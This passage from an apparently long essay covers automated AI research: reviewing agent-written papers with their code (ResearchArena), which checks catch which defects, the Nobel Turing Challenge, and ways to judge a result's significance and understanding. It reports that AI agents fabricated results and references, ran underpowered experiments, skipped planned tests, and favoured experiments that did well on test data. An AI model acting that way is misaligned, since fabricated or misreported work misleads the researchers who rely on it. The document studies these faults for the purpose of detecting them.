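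With invented values of α = −2 and β = 5, writing for acceptance is the better strategy once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. If AI makes such papers easier to produce and raises α to −1, the threshold falls to 20%. The model explains how the decline could sustain itself, but Liu and colleagues did not fit it to any real conference.

### Reviewing the paper together with its code

Zhang and colleagues built ResearchArena to find out how much a review changes when the reviewer can see the work behind the paper. They gave three agents brief guidelines and 13 topics in computer science. Each agent tried each topic three times, and each time it chose an idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The resulting 117 papers cost about $9 each.

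The Stanford reviewer scored each paper from its text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results, and looked up its references online. Finally, two of the human researchers checked each paper and its files for honesty and rigour, but not for novelty.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the paper alone, out of 10 | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
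| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or settings did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR (5.42) when reviewers saw only the text. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference when reviewers also had the code and logs.

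The fall in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the reviewers and the material they reviewed changed. Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7 for the same papers, a gap more than three times the largest fall in the table. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three agents' scores would have risen. Zhang and colleagues also did not put any human papers through the second kind of review, so nobody knows how far those papers' scores would have fallen.

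The human inspection is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues sort the faults into three failure modes:

- **Fabricated results.** One Kimi Code paper reported numbers that its program had generated by adding random variation to figures written in advance. A Claude Code paper claimed tests on 87 programs when the files supported only 20. This category also includes false references, some of which were real papers with wrong details.
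- **Underpowered experiments.** The agent used one small data set or one random starting value where the claim needed several. Codex often did this openly, calling its work a pilot study.
- **Mismatch between plan and execution.** The agent planned a comparison or a further test and never ran it.

More computing power did not help Codex, whose average score fell slightly when it repeated eight of the topics on much faster chips. Newer systems can avoid some of these faults. For example, extra correction steps in ScientistTwo removed its invented references.

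### Which check catches which defect

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, give cleaner evidence that inspecting the work behind a paper helps. They had a language model look for methodological faults in AI research, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code. Its accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%. Liu and colleagues quote 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version.

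The main proposals are to rerun the code, check every reference, and compare the paper with the raw results. Reading the code and logs takes longer but catches more.

| Defect | Rerun the code | Check references | Compare with raw results | Read the code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number that no experiment produced | usually | no | yes | yes |
| Invented numbers written into the code | no | no | no | yes |
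| A source that does not exist | no | yes | no | no |
| Test data mixed with training data | no | no | no | yes |
| The luckiest of many attempts | only with new random values | no | if all attempts are on file | yes |
| A closely related method left out | no | no | no | no |

A rerun can reproduce a lucky score. It would also have confirmed Kimi Code's invented figures and repeated the overlap in The AI Scientist's test data. Another of The AI Scientist's papers described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower is better, and a rerun would have reproduced both numbers without exposing the error.

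Logs matter most when a system has made many attempts, because the finished paper presents the one it selected and only the logs show how many others it tried. Luo and colleagues found that two AI research systems, including a version of The AI Scientist, favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when those experiments had weak earlier results. The researchers want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of any research that AI conducts on its own.

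Automated reviewers may be more useful for finding errors than for deciding which papers to accept. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that authors used to check their papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. The tool found critical errors in proofs and experiments, and human referees still decided which papers to accept. An author gains little by getting a flawed paper past such a tool, because the error is still there for a referee to find.

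None of the checks in the table would catch the omission of a closely related method. One Claude Code paper in ResearchArena closely resembled an earlier method called ShapleyPipe but neither cited it nor included a comparison with it. Checking a paper's references can't reveal a missing one, so someone has to search the literature for the idea itself. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the systems they examined had any reported method for checking that an idea was new.

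## Judging what a research result is worth

A paper can be honest, sound and new without being worth anyone's time. If someone multiplies two random 50-digit numbers, the product is correct and almost certainly new, but nobody needs it. The worth of a result depends on at least five properties:

- **Correct:** the claim is true.
- **New:** nobody had established it before.
- **Significant:** it matters to its field, usually because it changes what other researchers can do next.
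- **Useful:** it helps people with something other than research in the same field, such as treating a disease.
- **Understood:** people can explain why it is true and apply the idea to other cases.

A result can have some of these properties and lack others:

| Result | Correct | New | Significant | Useful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product of two random 50-digit numbers | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
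| Ptolemy's model of the planets, in its day | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A celebrated theorem in pure mathematics | yes | yes | yes | often not | by specialists |
| AI designs for gravitational-wave detectors | by calculation | yes | probably | if someone builds them | no |

Ptolemy's model wrongly put the Earth at the centre, but astronomers used it to predict the planets' positions for more than a thousand years. Results in pure mathematics are often correct but of little use. Shalit (2026) writes in *What's not new* that even some of the most profound ones matter only to a handful of other mathematicians.

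*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes the project that produced the detector designs. Hundreds of researchers have spent 20 to 30 years designing instruments to measure gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. An AI system found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive. Krenn and his collaborators can calculate how well the designs perform, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain why the designs work. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in a similar position in November, when computers had certified it but nobody could have read it.

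Krenn and Champion take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By this definition, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation. For example, a chemist who understands gases knows that heating a sealed bottle raises the pressure inside, without working out by how much. Nobody yet understands the new detectors in this sense.

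Significance, usefulness and understanding can all grow after publication. The mathematician András Juhász points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people developed large parts of mathematics for their beauty and later found practical uses for many of the results. A reasonable rating on the day of publication can therefore turn out to be far too low.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

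In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, proposed a goal for automated science that depends on the worth of the discoveries. Kitano (2021), *Nobel Turing Challenge*, states the goal as developing AI scientists that make major discoveries autonomously and win a Nobel Prize by 2050.

Kitano wants an AI that makes discoveries continuously and at scale with little human help, so one lucky discovery would not be enough. The AI must also choose its research topics strategically and explain in publications why a discovery matters, how it reached the result and what society could do with it.

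The name "Nobel Turing Challenge" combines a standard of quality with a test of whether a machine can be told apart from a human. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Feigenbaum test is a version in which an expert judges conversations about their own subject. Kitano would consider the challenge practically met when the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human. He compares this to Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of bitcoin, whose work people took seriously without knowing who he was.

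An AI could meet the quality standard without being indistinguishable from a human scientist, for example by curing a disease with a method so unlike human research that any expert would recognise it as a machine's. It could also talk exactly like a laureate and discover nothing. Kitano leaves open whether AI scientists will resemble human ones and hopes they will create an alternative form of science. Quality is therefore the more important half of the challenge, and indistinguishability mostly tests how well the AI communicates.

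Kitano's proposed method makes quality harder to judge. Human scientists try to choose questions that will lead to something important. He would have the AI generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, regardless of their importance, and expect some to prove major. Even a small error rate would then fill the list of apparent major results with false hits, as it does when a laboratory screens thousands of compounds for a few good ones.

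Kitano answers the objection that such a search is too inefficient by pointing to chess, where experts once thought brute force would fail. He acknowledges that science, unlike chess, has an open-ended space of hypotheses, imprecise descriptions and expensive tests. The rules of chess also determine the result of a game, whereas an experiment can confirm a hypothesis without establishing whether it is important.

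The prize is only a symbol of the standard, so it doesn't matter that an AI can't currently win one. A prize can also come long after the discovery. The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity, one of Kitano's examples, dates from 1977 and won the chemistry prize in 2000. With the same 23-year delay, an AI would have to make its discovery by 2027 to win by 2050.

### Whether progress is ahead of schedule

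King, who helps to organise the challenge, wrote in August 2026 that "Progress is ahead of schedule". The challenge has a single target date, so King was judging the trend rather than comparing progress with a plan. The judgement is plausible, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 24 years before the deadline. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but such a proof would meet any similar standard of quality.

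But a mathematician guided that proof, so it does not meet Kitano's requirement of autonomy. In the sciences that the Nobel Prizes do cover, Robin's and Co-Scientist's drug candidates have worked in tests on cells and tissue, which is far from a proven treatment. King also thinks that human scientists are still better at identifying important questions rather than just tractable ones. Identifying important questions is a large part of Kitano's second ability, so progress on that ability seems to be slower.

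Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025) presents the sceptics' case. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, accepted that AI can accelerate science but called it hype to say that a machine would make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists. He argued that AI has access to the world only through data, which makes it hard for AI to generate fresh questions. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher, thought AI would need to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning, and that excitement over language models was drawing attention away from research on this. The article also describes an AI model that could predict a planet's orbit around a star but had not learned the physical laws behind it.

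The same article reports that Doug Downey and colleagues tested 57 agents, which completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time. Figures like these can go out of date quickly. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete about 1% of projects with 13 independent steps. At 95% per step, it would complete about half.

The claim that AI cannot contribute fresh ideas has also weakened, since Moshkovitz thinks the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction. Kambhampati's point about questions has held up better, because people chose the problems in nearly all the successes so far. Gil's point fits the shadow evaluations, where agents abandoned good hypotheses after weak tests. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has met the challenge, but weak reasons to expect that it will not have met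 it by 2050.

### Five ways to measure significance

A Nobel committee has to decide whether a discovery is important enough. Bengt Nordén, who used to chair the chemistry committee, told Scientific American that he looks for a discovery that is useful, has great impact and opens a door to further understanding. Few results ever reach such a committee, so science also relies on quicker measures:

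| Measure | Usual delay | What it depends on | Effect of a flood of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | days to months | specialists' opinions | Experts have less time for each paper |
| Citations | several years | how often later papers mention the result | AI papers add citations that no person chose |
| Prizes | years to decades | a committee's choice among very few results | Nominators may never notice good work |
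| Forecasts of impact | almost none | patterns in past successes | Authors learn to write what the forecaster likes |
| Use by later work | years to centuries | whether other people needed the result | AI results may mainly support one another |

Experts can give ratings early, but they can't always say what they are rating. In the SciMuse project, more than a hundred research group leaders helped judge how interesting AI-generated ideas were. Krenn and Champion now have over 4,000 rated ideas and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Experts also change their minds. For example, Epoch AI removed a problem from its list because it no longer seemed important enough.

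Citations are easy to count but also easy to inflate. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers and each cites ten of the agent's earlier papers. Together they collect nearly 10,000 citations, even if nobody has read any of them. Researchers often compare a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same field and year. This would correct for a general rise in citations, but it would not show which citations came from someone who had used the result.

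AI could cause the flood of papers even without writing any of them entirely. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) describes a mathematician who plans and writes her own proof and uses a language model only to search the literature, look for counterexamples and speed up a program. She finishes in half the time. If all her colleagues did the same and kept working the same hours, they would write twice as many papers, and each paper would get half as much of their reading time.

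In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines what happens if universities keep rewarding papers as before. A mathematician can ask an agent to choose conjectures, settle them and check the work, and can produce several short papers a day without learning anything. Many of these papers will duplicate each other. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture at almost the same time, and two of them disclosed that AI had found theirs. Litt calls such papers "mispriced" because the rewards for them date from a time when they took expertise and months of work.

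This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Use by later work is the hardest of the five measures to fake, particularly when the later work is in another field or leads to a product. It is also the slowest, so a university can't use it to decide whom to hire this year.

### Forecasting the impact of research

A reliable forecast of a paper's impact would remove the need to wait for it. Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *FAME* that leading language models could not reliably distinguish papers that would later have high impact from ordinary ones. A method that tracks how research topics develop over time did substantially better on 3,200 papers from three fast-moving fields, and giving its signals to the language models improved their forecasts too. A paper's impact therefore seems to depend partly on where its field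 is going, which the paper's text may not reveal.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for Scientific Judge, a model trained on citation records. The model learned to judge which research had more potential, and it could also do this for papers from later years and in fields it had not trained on. Its advantage remained when the compared papers were matched by topic, date, authors and institutions, so it was not simply favouring famous laboratories. The two results are compatible, because a general model may lack a skill that specialised training can give it.

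Models can do well on tests like these by recalling a work's reputation instead of predicting its impact. *SciImpact* (2026), which asks models which of two works had more impact, acknowledges that some questions may be easy because a prizewinning or highly cited work is already well known. *PreScience* (2026), a forecasting test built from 98,000 papers related to AI, argues that language models should therefore forecast only papers that appeared after their training ended. A comparison with human experts should follow the same rule, with experts and models ranking the same new papers and evaluators checking the rankings several years later.

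Even a perfect forecast of citations would leave out much of a result's worth. Scientific Judge also provided the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas with high predicted impact. If papers on fashionable topics get more citations, Scientific Thinker will learn to favour those topics too. Carrying out a sample of its ideas would test them better than having another model rate them.

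Two studies compare AI's ideas with human research, but a fair standard was hard to find in both. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates an idea's potential from the citations similar papers received. AI ideas scored 0.387 on average, 21.3% below the 0.492 for human papers that built on the same earlier work. The gap was statistically significant in all 12 fields except mathematics.

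The estimate is weak for any single idea. On human papers, its correlation with the citations they received was only 0.155. Averages over many ideas are more reliable, but the human scores came from the papers' own citations and the AI scores from those of similar papers. The human ideas were also limited to those that had led to papers, while the AI ideas had not yet been tested by experiment. The result is a reason to suspect that AI proposes less important research, but it is not a good measure of the difference.

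*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that human communities went on to do. The proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and its motivation than on the concrete approach. This is consistent with ASI-Bench, where agents had difficulty turning a named method into a procedure. However, matching human papers is not a measure of a proposal's worth, because a useless proposal and a brilliant one that nobody else had thought of would both fail to match any human paper.

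### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

In mathematics, a solution to a famous problem used to be good evidence of significance. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that this was breaking down. The declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

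1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
2. The proxy worked because people could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions in a rush, without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work.
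4. Solutions can therefore pile up without the understanding that used to come with them, and students may lose the problems on which they would have developed their skills.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) traces the idea that mathematicians produce understanding to William Thurston, a Fields medallist who refused to begin from the question of how mathematicians prove theorems. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu describes Tao's division of the work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI and proof checkers speed up the first two, but digesting a proof, which turns it into understanding, is much harder to speed up. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, Gambhir (2026) mocked OpenAI's October release as a list of obscure facts that nobody can understand.

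The best reply came from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between powers that later helped him understand polynomials, so he agrees that people learn from working on problems they never solve. But he denies that understanding is the only right goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand and see problems as a means to that, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics.

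Gowers's reply weakens the first step of the argument but has little effect on the second. Even someone who cares only about solutions can accept that a solution from AI is weaker evidence of human understanding than one from a person. Universities and prize committees that relied on solutions to identify good mathematicians still need another measure.

Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but objects that universities rewarded the number of papers long before AI could write them. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become very good at proving theorems but stay poor at understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. The proof of the classification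 of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

Nguyen is right that using a theorem doesn't require understanding its proof, but somebody understood each part of that classification when they wrote it. Doğan's question is harder for the medallists to answer, because their declaration says that AI's ideas would never become fully alive without mathematicians to develop them. That is a prediction about AI, and predictions of this kind have a poor record. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, offers a better defence of human mathematicians. He imagines a machine that understands its theorems, explains them beautifully and asks deep questions of its own, but such a machine would still not, by itself, make any person understand the theorems.

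### Worth without human judges

Whether a field's results could still be judged without its scientists depends on the property. A proof checker or a repeated experiment can test correctness, and an AI can check novelty by searching the literature for earlier versions of a result. Usefulness can also be measured, because Cotra's stages remove only the field's scientists. Patients would still benefit from a new cancer drug that no biologist had worked on, and doctors could count how many recovered.

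Significance is harder to define without people. Krenn and Champion want measures of novelty, surprise and interest that apply equally to humans and machines. One candidate is *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how much an observation changes what someone believes:

S = Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

Here *p* is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation, *q* is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If an experiment shifts two rival theories from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the surprise is about 0.53 bits. The figure is the same whether the theories concern the cause of a cancer or the number of pebbles on a beach, so surprise alone is not enough to judge which experiment was worth doing.

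IBM's Chef Watson, a 2013 program that invented recipes, shows one way to judge new work without a human judge. It used Bayesian surprise to estimate how new a dish was, and data that included people's flavour ratings to estimate how pleasant it would be. The program could run without a human taster, but its estimates still depended on human preferences. An AI scientist trained on citations would depend on past scientists' judgments in the same way, and its standards might stop changing once human scientists left.

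Use by later work is a more promising definition, because AIs can use each other's results. But a field could become busy and pointless. Agents might prove 10,000 theorems about a game they had invented, with each theorem essential to 50 others. A benchmark could exclude these by counting only uses outside the game, such as settling a question that people had already asked, shortening proofs in another area or improving a machine. This works quite well for chemistry and medicine, but it would undervalue pure mathematics, where outside uses may take centuries to appear or never appear.

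Understanding poses the most serious problem for the stages. De Regt and Dieks's definition could apply to an AI, but it is hard to know whether a computer has avoided an exact calculation, as the definition requires. Krenn and Champion propose testing whether the AI can teach the idea instead, but they concede that the test can't be run on a large scale. In any case, the medallists mean human understanding. If progress in mathematics means that people understand more of it, an AI-only field makes no progress until people learn from its results.

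The stage a field has reached can therefore depend on how progress is measured. In the notation for Cotra's stages, P(0,A) is the progress AIs make alone. If progress means worthwhile theorems, mathematics has very probably reached adequacy. If progress means human understanding and nobody outside the field studies the theorems, P(0,A) is zero, and mathematics can't reach even adequacy, however good the AI becomes. Supremacy would be possible on this measure only if outsiders learned more from the AIs than everyone, including mathematicians, learns now.

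Krenn and Champion call for a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine discoveries, draw diagrams and set exercises to check that people had understood. As a warning, they cite a one-page story Ted Chiang published in 2000, in which humans have given up original research and interpret the work of genetically enhanced "metahumans". Good AI teachers could make interpreting discoveries much more rewarding than it sounds. But mathematicians already interpret results as part of their work, so someone would have to decide whether people who did only that had left the field.

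People could also return later to inspect the AIs' work, which a fair test of the stages would require. They would need years to learn which results mattered, and the longer they stayed away, the fewer of them would have the training to judge. After a generation, the inspectors might have learned all their mathematics from the AIs they were inspecting. An independent verdict would require some mathematicians to keep working and teaching outside the AI-run field, even if they no longer sped up its progress.
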